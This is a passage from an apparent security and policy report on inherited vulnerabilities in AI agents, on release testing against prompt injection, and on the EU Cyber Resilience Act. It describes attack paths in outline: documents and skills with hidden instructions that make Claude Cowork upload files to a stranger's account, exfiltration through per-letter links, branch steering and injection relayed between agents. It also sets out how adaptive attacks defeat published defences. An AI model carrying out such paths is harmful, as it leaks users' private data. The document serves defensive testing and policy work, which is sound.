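Other vendors did not learn the lesson quickly enough. In July 2026, six months after Radware published ZombieAgent, Ayush Paul got private facts out of Claude using links that each stood for one letter. Anthropic and OpenAI had no shared code to patch, but both had apparently assumed that an agent can't leak data through web addresses if it can't write its own.

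### The patch gap

OpenAI's fixes at least reached every ChatGPT user without anyone installing anything. When downstream makers or users have to install a fix, there is a patch gap, the time between an upstream fix and its arrival in a particular product. Cursor and Windsurf, for example, went months without Chromium's fixes.

Publishing a fix makes a flaw more dangerous for products that haven't adopted it yet. Anyone can compare an open-source program before and after a fix and see which lines changed. If the new version checks the length of an incoming message, the old one probably mishandles long messages. An attacker who studies the fix has to read only a few lines, while the person who discovered the flaw may have searched through millions. OX Security found that Cursor and Windsurf still had a Chromium flaw for which Google had paid the finder $250,000. By then, an attacker could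 work from Google's fix instead of repeating the original research.

Writing a fix is often quicker than applying it. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that serious flaws take about two weeks to fix on average, although some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that vulnerabilities attackers are exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to Moody's. The two figures cover different sets of flaws, so they give only a rough idea of how much longer applying a fix takes.

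Attackers sometimes learn of a flaw before a fix is available. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, according to The Next Web. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that word of the flaws had leaked early and that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, a change to the environment that can allow time for a patch. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation. *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), calls the fixes "only the beginning" and argues for sustained investment in shared software.

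### More flaws than anyone can patch

Downstream makers also have to choose among a growing number of fixes. The security company VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by 9 November (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The French technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That would be about 1,400 flaws, or more than four a day.

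The low percentage of flaws known to be exploited is a good reason to patch those first, but not to leave the rest unpatched. Nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and the figure includes only attacks that somebody noticed. A flaw that attackers ignore in an ordinary program may also become more attractive in an agent with access to a company's files.

Anthropic's list of flaws found with Claude shows how far patches can lag behind reports. On 22 May 2026, 97 of the 1,596 reported flaws had patches, according to a copy of the figures posted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, the patched share had risen from 6% to 12%, but the number of flaws without a known patch had also risen, from 1,499 to 4,458.

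Some of these reports will never need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them to maintainers without an independent check and warns that they may include false positives. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, had analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

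VulnCheck reports only 217 flaws fixed, 15 of them since early September, while Anthropic reports 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, attributes the difference to what each side counts. VulnCheck uses the entries that the ledger marks "fixed", while Anthropic includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its sharp tone.

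VulnCheck also argues that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The better evidence for this comes from an earlier VulnCheck analysis, which identified several patches that predate Anthropic's reports. VulnCheck also cites the ledger's duplicates, which rose from two to 1,670 in two months, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the increase doesn't support the claim. If other researchers can find the same flaws independently, attackers probably can too, so reporting a flaw privately may not keep it secret.

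Even the figure of 629 covers only upstream patches. Anthropic counts a flaw as "patched upstream" once a patch has landed, but cautions that the patch may not be widely installed. The ledger also omits a project's name until the disclosure window closes. So a fix can be visible in the project's code before downstream makers can learn from the ledger that it affects them.

The same engineers have to find time for all the fixes that do arrive. Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Anyone maintaining a fork has to merge changes like these into code that may differ greatly from the original.

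### When is an inherited flaw fixed?

A vendor that calls an inherited flaw fixed should be able to show that its remedy passes five tests.

1. New attacks fail as well as the reported one. Testers who know how the fix works should make repeated attempts, and the vendor should publish the numbers of attempts and successes. Radware needed only weeks to defeat OpenAI's August fix.
2. The fix removes the condition that made the attack possible, wherever that condition occurs. For ShadowLeak, the condition was that private data could influence which outside address the agent contacted. OpenAI's first fix dealt only with data written into the address.
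3. The harmful action stays blocked even if the model obeys the attacker. If the remedy is only training or a filter, the vendor should say that it has reduced the risk and give the remaining success rate.
4. The product can still do its job. An agent that abandons the user's task is safer only in the sense that a disconnected one is, and its users may turn the protection off.
5. Every supported product that contains the part has the correction, and the vendor gives a version or date for each. Until then, only the upstream part is fixed.

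Anthropic's change to Claude Code's startup does well on the second and third tests, if the claim covers only code that runs before the user agrees. The Cowork proxy passes the third test for uploads to Anthropic's API, but we don't know if it passes the fifth because Anthropic has not said whether Claude.ai received a similar change. An updated copy of Chromium can pass all five tests for a known flaw, so outdated components are the easiest inherited weakness to repair properly.

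Retraining a model to ignore hidden instructions isn't enough to pass the third test, because that test assumes the model has already obeyed them. The model's maker can make hijacking rarer for every customer at once, but only each product's developers can ensure that a hijacked model can't do a particular kind of harm. A claim that such a flaw is fixed therefore has to specify which product and which harm it covers.

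## What should be verified before a more capable agent ships?

Claude Cowork launched with a data leak that Anthropic had known about for eleven weeks. Antigravity launched with leaks that Johann Rehberger had described publicly three months earlier. Finding these flaws required no new research, only someone at each vendor whose job was to check the new product against old reports before release.

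### A release check in seven steps

Some of the steps below come from published practice. The others are inferences from the cases of Cowork, Antigravity and similar products.

1. List every model, service, library and host program that the new product reuses, along with settings copied from older products, such as an egress allowlist. For code, this is ordinary practice, which Anthropic describes as pinning versions, verifying signatures and reviewing source. Extending the list to models, services and settings is an inference.
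2. Collect all open reports on each part, including those that the vendor closed as out of scope, informative or intended. This is an inference from the number of closed reports that later turned out to matter.
3. Replay each old attack on the new product, then let the testers change it. Replaying before launch is an inference, though Rehberger did the same with Antigravity a week after its launch. Changing the attack is published practice. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, advises that tests for agent hijacking "need to be adaptive", even for systems that resist the known attacks.
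4. Score each flaw's severity again, counting the data and actions that the new product puts within reach. This too is an inference. Manifold Security's two ratings for the forged click in Claude for Chrome, 7.7 and 9.6, show how much the answer can change.
5. Examine every function behind each allowed address. Anthropic published this lesson after the Cowork flaw.
6. Test the boundaries on the assumption that an attacker already controls the model. This follows Anthropic's advice to design containment first and steer the model's behaviour second. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions its holder may take, so security teams have to verify on whose behalf an agent acts.
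7. For every path that still works, fix it, withhold the capability that it depends on, or ship with a public notice that describes it. Vendors have done all of these at times. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too high, and GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat. Requiring a decision on every path before launch is an inference.

### Applying the check to Cowork

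The table applies the first six steps to Cowork as it stood in January 2026. The limit for the replay is based on PromptArmor's attack, which the company published two days after the launch without access to Anthropic's code. The other effort figures are rough estimates.

| Step | What the team would have found | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| List the parts | Cowork's sandbox could contact Anthropic's API, as Claude.ai's could | A day or two |
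| Collect reports | Rehberger's October report, which Anthropic had accepted | Hours, if staff can search reports by part |
| Replay attacks | A file from the connected folder reaches a second Anthropic account | Under two days |
| Score again | The data at risk now includes every file in a connected folder | About an hour |
| Examine functions | The Files API accepts uploads with any customer's key | Days, or longer for a site like GitHub |
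| Assume a hijack | Code in the virtual machine can send a file out | Under a day |

The team could have caught the flaw most easily by collecting old reports, but only if it had searched by component rather than by product, because Rehberger's report was about Claude.ai, not Claude Code.

Examining the API's functions or assuming that the model had been hijacked would have exposed the flaw even without Rehberger's report. Assuming a hijack is also more conclusive than repeating his prompt. Claude refused his instructions for some time before he found wording that worked, so a tester who tried the original prompt a few times might have concluded that the attack no longer worked. By playing the role of the hijacked model, the tester can write the upload code directly and needs only one attempt.

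Acting on the test results would have been much harder than running the tests. Anthropic couldn't delete the allowlist entry because Cowork needed it, but it could have delayed the launch to build the proxy it added later. It could also have shipped on time with a notice that a malicious document might make Claude upload files from a connected folder to a stranger's account. Attackers would have learned little from the notice, since Rehberger's post was already public, and subscribers would have had a much better reason to keep their loan documents out of that folder than a general warning about "suspicious actions" gave them.

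A check is easy to design for a flaw that is already known, so other cases are a fairer test. Replaying the attacks in old reports would have caught the leaks that Antigravity inherited from Windsurf. The hijack test would have caught the mistake in Claude Code's sandbox that turned an empty allowlist into unlimited access, because a single request to any outside address would have succeeded. It might well have missed the sandbox's other flaw, which required a malformed address. These checks would also have been less effective for the editors in Ari Marzouk's IDEsaster research, because there were few old reports to collect and a tester would have had to know which ordinary editor features could send data out.

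### What a clean test result means

One successful attack shows that a path is open, but failed attempts only put an upper bound on how often attacks could succeed. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be 3%, enough to hijack 300 of every 10,000 agents that read the attack.

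A large test with no successful attacks gives a tighter bound. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) saw no successes in 949 attempts on GPT-5.5, for which the formula gives about 0.3%. They report 0.4%, from a slightly more cautious method. The model had no added defence, but they warn against concluding that it is immune, since a stronger attacker might have succeeded.

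The formula's assumptions don't hold against an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker learns from each failure, so the 200th attempt is likely to be better than the first. Once some wording works, the attacker can reuse it. An average over earlier attempts doesn't measure what matters here, which is whether a working attack exists and how much effort it takes to find.

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker spent up to 500 rounds trying to make models disclose protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. A tester who had stopped after 240 clean rounds would have calculated an upper bound of 1.25% on the leak rate per round, shortly before the defence failed. A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. That result also depends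 on how good the attacks were, but the filter could block a leak even after an attack had succeeded against the model.

### When the attacker moves second

The best-known study of adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. It tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, using attacks tailored to each one. The published attack success rates for most of these defences were near zero.

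The researchers used four kinds of attack. They calculated which changes to the text would most affect the model, used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks, and had a language model rewrite the most promising attempts over many generations. The fourth kind came from an online contest with more than 500 human participants. In each case, earlier results guided later attempts.

Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. The table shows some of those against prompt injection.

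| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Filters out text that looks like an attack | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters out text that looks like an attack | 71% |
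| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. PromptGuard also did fairly well against the fixed attacks tested by He, Wang and colleagues, which succeeded 10.3% of the time. The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human contestants between them succeeded in all of them.

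These results are worst cases. The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to beat each defence, set no tight limit on computing power, and let attackers see the confidence scores of the filters they were attacking. An ordinary criminal may have none of these advantages, but release testers are supposed to look for the worst case. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

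*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from Gray Swan's contest on indirect injection, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Contestants controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a file. They could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action they had to trigger. They succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

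The contest's much lower rate is not directly comparable to the 90% in the earlier study. It counts every failed attempt by every contestant, including beginners, while the earlier study measured how often a determined attacker eventually got in. Successes in the contest also grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

*AutoDojo* (2026) describes a tool that automates part of this work. It improves its attacks by learning only whether each one worked, which a real attacker could often observe. With few attempts, it did better than fixed attacks against many defences that had looked strong. It succeeded most when the user's request relied on content an attacker could write to fill in the details. Release tests should therefore include vague requests, such as asking an agent to deal with whatever is in the inbox.

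Better defences exist. *CoDeL* (2026) trained a defence against an attacker that adapted during training. Two sets of adaptive attacks that were not used in training then succeeded against it 8.1% and 12.4% of the time. Attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 18.9% of the time in the first of these tests (which used AutoDojo), 2% of the time when the attacks were fixed, and 96% of the time in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The set-ups differed, but with a range this wide, a success rate is of little use unless the vendor also states how many attempts the attacker had and what the attacker knew.

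### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), isolates the planning model from untrusted text. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke works this way. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

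Suppose the homeowner wants the due date of a plumber's invoice added to her calendar. CaMeL's planner, the privileged model, receives her request but none of her emails. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the date and creates a calendar entry. The second, quarantined model reads the invoice and returns the date. If the invoice contains hidden instructions to send her bank letters to a stranger, the letters aren't sent, because the program has no step that sends anything. Security engineers call this property control-flow integrity.

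The stranger could still make the quarantined model return a false date. In a program that sends email, he might change the recipient's address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in its own interpreter, which records where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, such a policy can stop private data from going to an address that came from an untrusted document.

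This protection makes the agent less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the original results, in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger loss on professional tasks that one agent delegates to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Stronger models seem better at writing a complete program in advance.

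The performance loss is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the plan has to cover everything that might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. They also found that this design doesn't prevent an attack they call branch steering. For example, a plan might include a step for closing cookie pop-ups, and an attacker can design an advertisement that looks like one. The agent then clicks the advertisement as part of its plan and opens the attacker's website.

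CaMeL has trouble whenever the user asks the agent to follow a document's instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that, without security policies, an attack succeeded when the task was to read a file and follow its instructions. CaMeL's designers had excluded this kind of case from their threat model. With policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category also succeeded on one model. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness fell sharply. The January attack on Cowork was similar, because the hidden instructions were in a skill that the user had asked Claude to apply. CaMeL's separation of models might not have stopped that attack, but a policy that allowed files from the folder to go only to the user's own account would have.

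Combining secure agents can also create a new flaw. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both ignored the instruction. But the agent in charge then included the summary in its message to the third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the message as a request from its user and added an email to its plan.

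Multi-CaMeL, a proposed defense, keeps instructions and data in separate channels when one agent calls another. In its developers' tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points. Before release, a system therefore needs its own hijack test, even if every agent in it has passed one.

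Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe Research caution that CaMeL and similar designs have mostly been tested on fixed attacks, the method that made the 12 broken defences look strong. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent reduced attackers' success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it did no better, at 2.6%. The result is only mildly encouraging because the test used one small model and one attack template. A better reason to expect these designs to hold up is that an attacker has to find a harmful action that fixed rules allow, which takes more than persuading a model.

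### The Rule of Two

Few vendors will rebuild an existing agent around CaMeL before its next release. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

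An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the vendor needs another reliable way to validate them.

The rule extends Willison's lethal trifecta by counting changes of state, such as deleting a file, alongside sending data out. Meta's original diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". Willison (2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm even without access to anything private. The rule's designers accepted this and now describe the rule as a minimum.

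Cowork had all three properties in January, and it uploaded the file without asking anyone. Under the rule, Anthropic would have had to add an approval step or remove a property. Approval would have been weak protection because people rarely refuse. Blocking uploads to other accounts would have left Cowork with all three properties, since it could still change files and search the web. The rule is therefore useful for identifying products that need close examination, but it is too coarse to show whether a particular attack path is open.

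Starting a new session clears the model's context, but many agents keep memory, project files or scheduled tasks between sessions. Anthropic warns that an injection in any of these loads again each time the agent starts. A product team that relies on separate sessions to contain injections should check what carries over.

### If prompt injection has no cure, can any agent pass?

OpenAI has said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said much the same. If every agent has a known vulnerability that nobody can fix, a rule against shipping agents with known flaws would seem to block every release. The same objection could apply to the EU's rule on known exploitable vulnerabilities.

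The objection overlooks that vendors can close specific attack paths even though prompt injection in general has no cure. Rehberger's upload attack followed one such path, which PromptArmor repeated in Cowork. Anthropic then closed the path there with a proxy, which did not make Claude itself harder to mislead. Narisetty and colleagues call prompt injection in an agent with tools "an authorization problem, not a content problem", and vendors can solve authorization problems one by one.

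The release check therefore requires a decision about each attack path that someone has described well enough to repeat, not a model that nobody can fool. An attack that works once in twenty attempts should still count as repeatable, because an attacker can keep trying.

Some attack paths are hard to separate from the product's purpose. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages and sends replies can be tricked into sending a bad reply, and no proxy can reliably identify which replies the user would have wanted. The vendor can limit the damage, for example by allowing replies only to existing contacts, and describe the remaining risk in a notice. Short of withholding the product, it would be unreasonable to demand more.

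If notices are allowed, a vendor could publish one sentence about prompt injection and treat every later report as covered by it, much as Google did at first with Mindgard's report on Antigravity. To prevent this, a notice should specify the data at risk, the action an attacker could cause and any setting that stops it. A report that doesn't match the notice then counts as a new flaw.

A more serious objection is that closing known paths leaves unknown ones open. Radware, for example, reported a way around OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak within weeks. The hijack test helps because it starts from the exits and doesn't depend on how the attacker got in. It can find unreported paths, but only those the testers think to try.

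### Who should do the checking?

Only the vendor can do the whole check, because outsiders can't see closed reports or a full list of reused parts. The product team knows the new design best, but it has a launch date to meet. A separate security team with the authority to delay a release would be better placed to judge the results.

Adaptive testing benefits from outside testers. Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies keep using human testers and tell them about every defence in the system. They also advise academics who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, since its designers often know best where it is weak.

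Before a new agent is released, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI could test it against attacks that its vendor doesn't have and tell the vendor which ones worked. After the contest on indirect injection, Dziemian and colleagues gave the full set of attacks only to these two government institutes. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, so it can't replay most of the attacks that beat a competitor's model, even though some strategies worked across several model families and 21 of the 41 scenarios. Anthropic has called for red-teaming across vendors, which would serve a similar purpose.

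Security companies already do some of this after launch. In April 2026, Pluto Security examined the public beta of Claude Managed Agents, an Anthropic cloud service that uses the same isolation engine as Cowork. It found that any program in the sandbox could read the token it used to pass through the egress proxy, and that the token listed every allowed address. This wasn't a break-in, and Pluto acknowledges that some of what it found was deliberate. But if an outside firm could get the list of addresses that need examining, the vendor's own staff could get it before release. PromptArmor now publishes a benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, which reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Such firms have a commercial reason to find failures, but a vendor can settle most disputes by repeating the attack.

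Companies that deploy an agent have to check whatever they add to it, because the vendor can't test every combination of connectors. Anthropic also points out that a tool hosted by someone else can change its behaviour after a customer has approved it. A customer who connects a new mailbox or database should at least repeat the hijack test with harmless data, and again when the tool changes.

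## What do laws and official standards already require?

Checking a new agent against old vulnerability reports is voluntary now, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will require parts of that check. The Act covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network. The manufacturer, meaning the company that markets the product under its own name, has most of the duties. American companies have to comply when they supply products in the EU.

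| Subject | What the manufacturer must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Known flaws | Release products without known exploitable vulnerabilities | 11 December 2027 |
| Components | Take care that third-party parts, including free open-source ones, don't compromise the product | 11 December 2027 |
| Upstream reports | Tell a component's maker about a flaw found in it, and share any fix | 11 December 2027 |
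| Records | List the main components, and document known flaws and relevant information from outsiders | 11 December 2027 |
| Disclosure | Publish details of fixed flaws and the products they affect | 11 December 2027 |
| Exploited flaws | Warn the authorities within 24 hours and send details within 72 | 11 September 2026 |

A product that is on the market before December 2027 has to meet the main requirements only if it is substantially modified after that date. The duty to report exploited flaws covers older products too. Breaking any of these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

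The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that the guidance isn't binding but that enforcement authorities are expected to consult it. An unofficial guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), reports that the guidance changed none of the dates and that reporting began on schedule in September. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Since the rule on known flaws does not apply yet, no regulator has had to decide what it means for an AI agent.

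### Is a prompt-injection path a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". The upload path in Claude Cowork seems to fit both definitions, since PromptArmor extracted a confidential file using only a document that a user might plausibly have downloaded.

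The Act doesn't define "known". The European Commission's March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* counts a flaw as known if it is in a public database such as the CVE list. A flaw may also be known through a researcher's private report, the manufacturer's own tests, or prominent coverage in reliable media. The manufacturer then has limited time to confirm that the report is true and applies to its product.

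On this reading, the rule applies even if nobody assigned the flaw a CVE. Anthropic had accepted Johann Rehberger's report, but it concerned Claude.ai, and the draft doesn't settle whether a flaw a company knows about in one product is also "known" in its next one. If it isn't, a vendor is better off not searching its old reports, and the Act loses most of its value against inherited flaws.

The stricter reading is more convincing. Under the draft, manufacturers are already expected to investigate whether a published flaw applies to their own product, and it would be odd to expect less when the earlier product is also theirs. On this reading, Anthropic would have had eleven weeks to investigate before it launched Cowork, which looks like more than a limited time.

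Antigravity is a harder case, because Google could have learned of the inherited leaks from Rehberger's blog. The draft lists "specialised cybersecurity publications" among the media that can make a flaw known, but a regulator would have to decide whether one researcher's blog is prominent enough.

It is also unclear how the rule applies to prompt injection in general. If a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions counted as a known exploitable vulnerability, no company could legally sell an agent in the EU. Regulators are unlikely to interpret the rule that way, because it applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" that every manufacturer must carry out. The draft lets the manufacturer weigh a flaw's severity, exploitability and likely impact before deciding whether to fix it first.

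However, regulators can't easily dismiss the whole subject as model safety. The Act's preamble lists adversarial attacks among the "AI specific vulnerabilities" that makers of high-risk AI systems should assess. A repeatable path, such as the upload to a stranger's account, would most likely count as a vulnerability. The general tendency would then fall under the Act's broader requirements, which include a secure default configuration, a limited attack surface and measures to reduce the impact of an incident. Both conclusions are inferences from the text.

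Letting manufacturers weigh the risk creates a loophole, since a vendor could judge its own known leak acceptable. But the vendor must include its risk assessment in the product's technical documentation, which the authorities can demand, and tell users about foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant risks. A vendor that shipped a known leak would therefore leave written evidence of the decision, which outsiders don't have for Cowork's launch.

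### Does the Act cover hosted agents?

The Act applies to a product and its "remote data processing". This term means processing on distant servers that the manufacturer designed, or had designed, and that the product needs for one of its functions. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance includes software that users obtain and run on their own systems, including browser extensions. It excludes web applications used only through a browser, unless they support the functions of a covered product.

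The table applies this test to some of the products in which researchers found flaws.

| Product | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Windsurf and Antigravity | Covered | Users install them |
| Claude for Chrome | Covered | It is a browser extension |
| Cowork's desktop app | Covered, probably including cloud tasks | The app depends on Anthropic's servers for them |
| ChatGPT in a browser | Not covered by itself | Users install nothing |
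| ChatGPT's iPhone app | Covered, along with the servers it needs | Users install it, and OpenAI runs the servers |

Whether the Act covers a flaw can therefore depend on how the user reaches the agent. ShadowLeak, for example, sent data out from OpenAI's own servers. If a phone app needs those servers to run Deep Research, they are arguably part of a covered product, even though the browser version is not. The exclusion may make little practical difference for a company that offers both an app and a website. A company whose agent exists only as a website could avoid the Act entirely, though a separate EU directive on network security covers larger cloud providers.

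No official example settles these cases. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, the Commission's examples cover a banking app, a thermostat, an e-reader, an industrial robot and a mobile network, but not an AI agent.

The Act also leaves a gap when one company rents a model from another. Cursor can run on Claude, but Anthropic, not Cursor, designed that service, so the Act doesn't treat it as part of Cursor's product. Cursor would have to consider the model's weaknesses in its risk assessment, but Anthropic would have no duty under the Act to make its hosted model safe for Cursor's users. If a company ships an open model inside its program, the model looks much more like a component. Even then, the Act defines software as computer code, and a trained model consists mostly of numbers, so lawyers could argue about whether it counts.

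Some agents will face stricter assessment before sale because the Act lists browsers as "important" products. A later regulation describes each category on the list, and its description of browsers, reproduced in Springlex's *Important products with digital elements* (2025), expressly includes "browsers with AI agent integration". Products are classified by their core function, so a code editor does not count as important just because it contains a copy of Chromium. An extension such as Claude for Chrome may not count as a browser, even though it can do much of what an AI browser does.

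### When does a new feature make a new product?

A substantial modification is a change that affects a product's compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters its intended purpose. The modified version counts as newly placed on the market, so the manufacturer must assess it again and ensure it has no known exploitable vulnerabilities. This is the closest the law comes to requiring manufacturers to recheck an agent for old flaws before releasing it with new powers.

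According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a change of any size matters if it creates new ways to attack the product, or makes an attack more likely or more harmful, in a way the manufacturer hadn't considered. The Act gives the example of a small change, a new input element that requires the manufacturer to check what users enter. Addleshaw Goddard mentions updates that materially alter data flows or add interfaces that outsiders can reach.

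Many agent features seem to meet this test. A new connector to a user's email brings in text from strangers and gives the agent access to private data that could leak. A setting like "Act without asking" removes an approval step, even though it adds no data or connection. The lack of that step made the forged click in Claude for Chrome more severe.

However, a vendor can reduce the number of reassessments by anticipating new features in its first risk assessment. This is reasonable if the vendor has analysed those features. A line saying that the agent may later gain "further integrations" should not be enough, because nobody can assess what an unnamed integration would expose.

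A model change is harder to classify. A more capable model can expose more data, as it did in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, and a vendor can switch models on its servers without changing anything on the user's computer. If the servers are part of the product, a switch that raises the risk could be a substantial modification. Repeating the whole assessment for every model update would be impractical, and the published summaries of the guidance don't address this.

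Security fixes usually don't count as substantial modifications, so the proxy that Anthropic added to Cowork would probably not have required a new assessment. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed changes to the final guidance that make routine fixes less likely to bring a disproportionate burden. A vendor that feared a full reassessment might delay merging an upstream fix for an inherited flaw.

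### Can a vendor call it a preview?

Anthropic first released Cowork as a "research preview". The Act lets companies supply unfinished software that doesn't comply, but only for as long as they need to test it. The software must carry a visible sign that it doesn't comply and will be available only for testing. According to the preamble, the manufacturer should first assess the risks and meet the security requirements as far as possible.

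A preview like Cowork's would have trouble meeting these conditions. Anthropic offered it to paying subscribers for everyday work on their own files, which is hard to describe as testing alone. A regulator might accept normal use as a form of testing, but the vendor would still need to display the sign. Anthropic could also have blocked the known path before launch, so it would have difficulty arguing that it had complied as far as possible.

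### Who has to tell whom?

The voluntary disclosure standards leave most of these decisions to the vendor. The Act makes some of them compulsory but exempts several common kinds of inherited flaw.

A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. Under the European Commission's draft, this requirement covers only flaws in the component itself. The draft encourages manufacturers to report flaws that arise from combining the component with other code, but does not require it. Most of Ari Marzouk's IDEsaster findings arose from such combinations.

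A manufacturer also has no duty to report if the component has no maintainer, or if the manufacturer no longer relies on the original maker for updates. Anthropic's archived SQLite server would fall under the first exception. A company with its own fork can fall under the second, so it could fix a flaw in its copy without telling the original maker. The maker of an editor that still merges Microsoft's updates to VS Code would have to report. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance also removes the duty when the manufacturer can confirm that the original maker already knows about the flaw. This should reduce duplicate reports.

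The Act probably would not have required Anthropic to repair its archived example SQLite server, because free open-source code generally doesn't count as a commercial product unless its maker earns money from it. But a company that sold an agent containing a copy would be responsible for the whole product, including the copied code. The Act's preamble suggests checking a component's update history, looking it up in vulnerability databases or running extra security tests. The update history would have shown that the server was archived.

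A manufacturer has no general duty to write to every company that uses its part. But once it releases a security update, it must publish a description of the flaw, its severity, the affected product and what users should do. In justified cases, it may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. The Act makes no exception for flaws that the manufacturer found itself.

This would change the outcome for Claude Code's sandbox. Claude Code is installed software, so a silent fix like the one in March 2026 would be hard to defend once the duty applies. The public record of the earlier flaw covered only the library. The Act requires information that lets users identify the affected product, which supports Aonan Guan's view that Claude Code's users needed their own notice.

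### Reporting flaws that attackers have used

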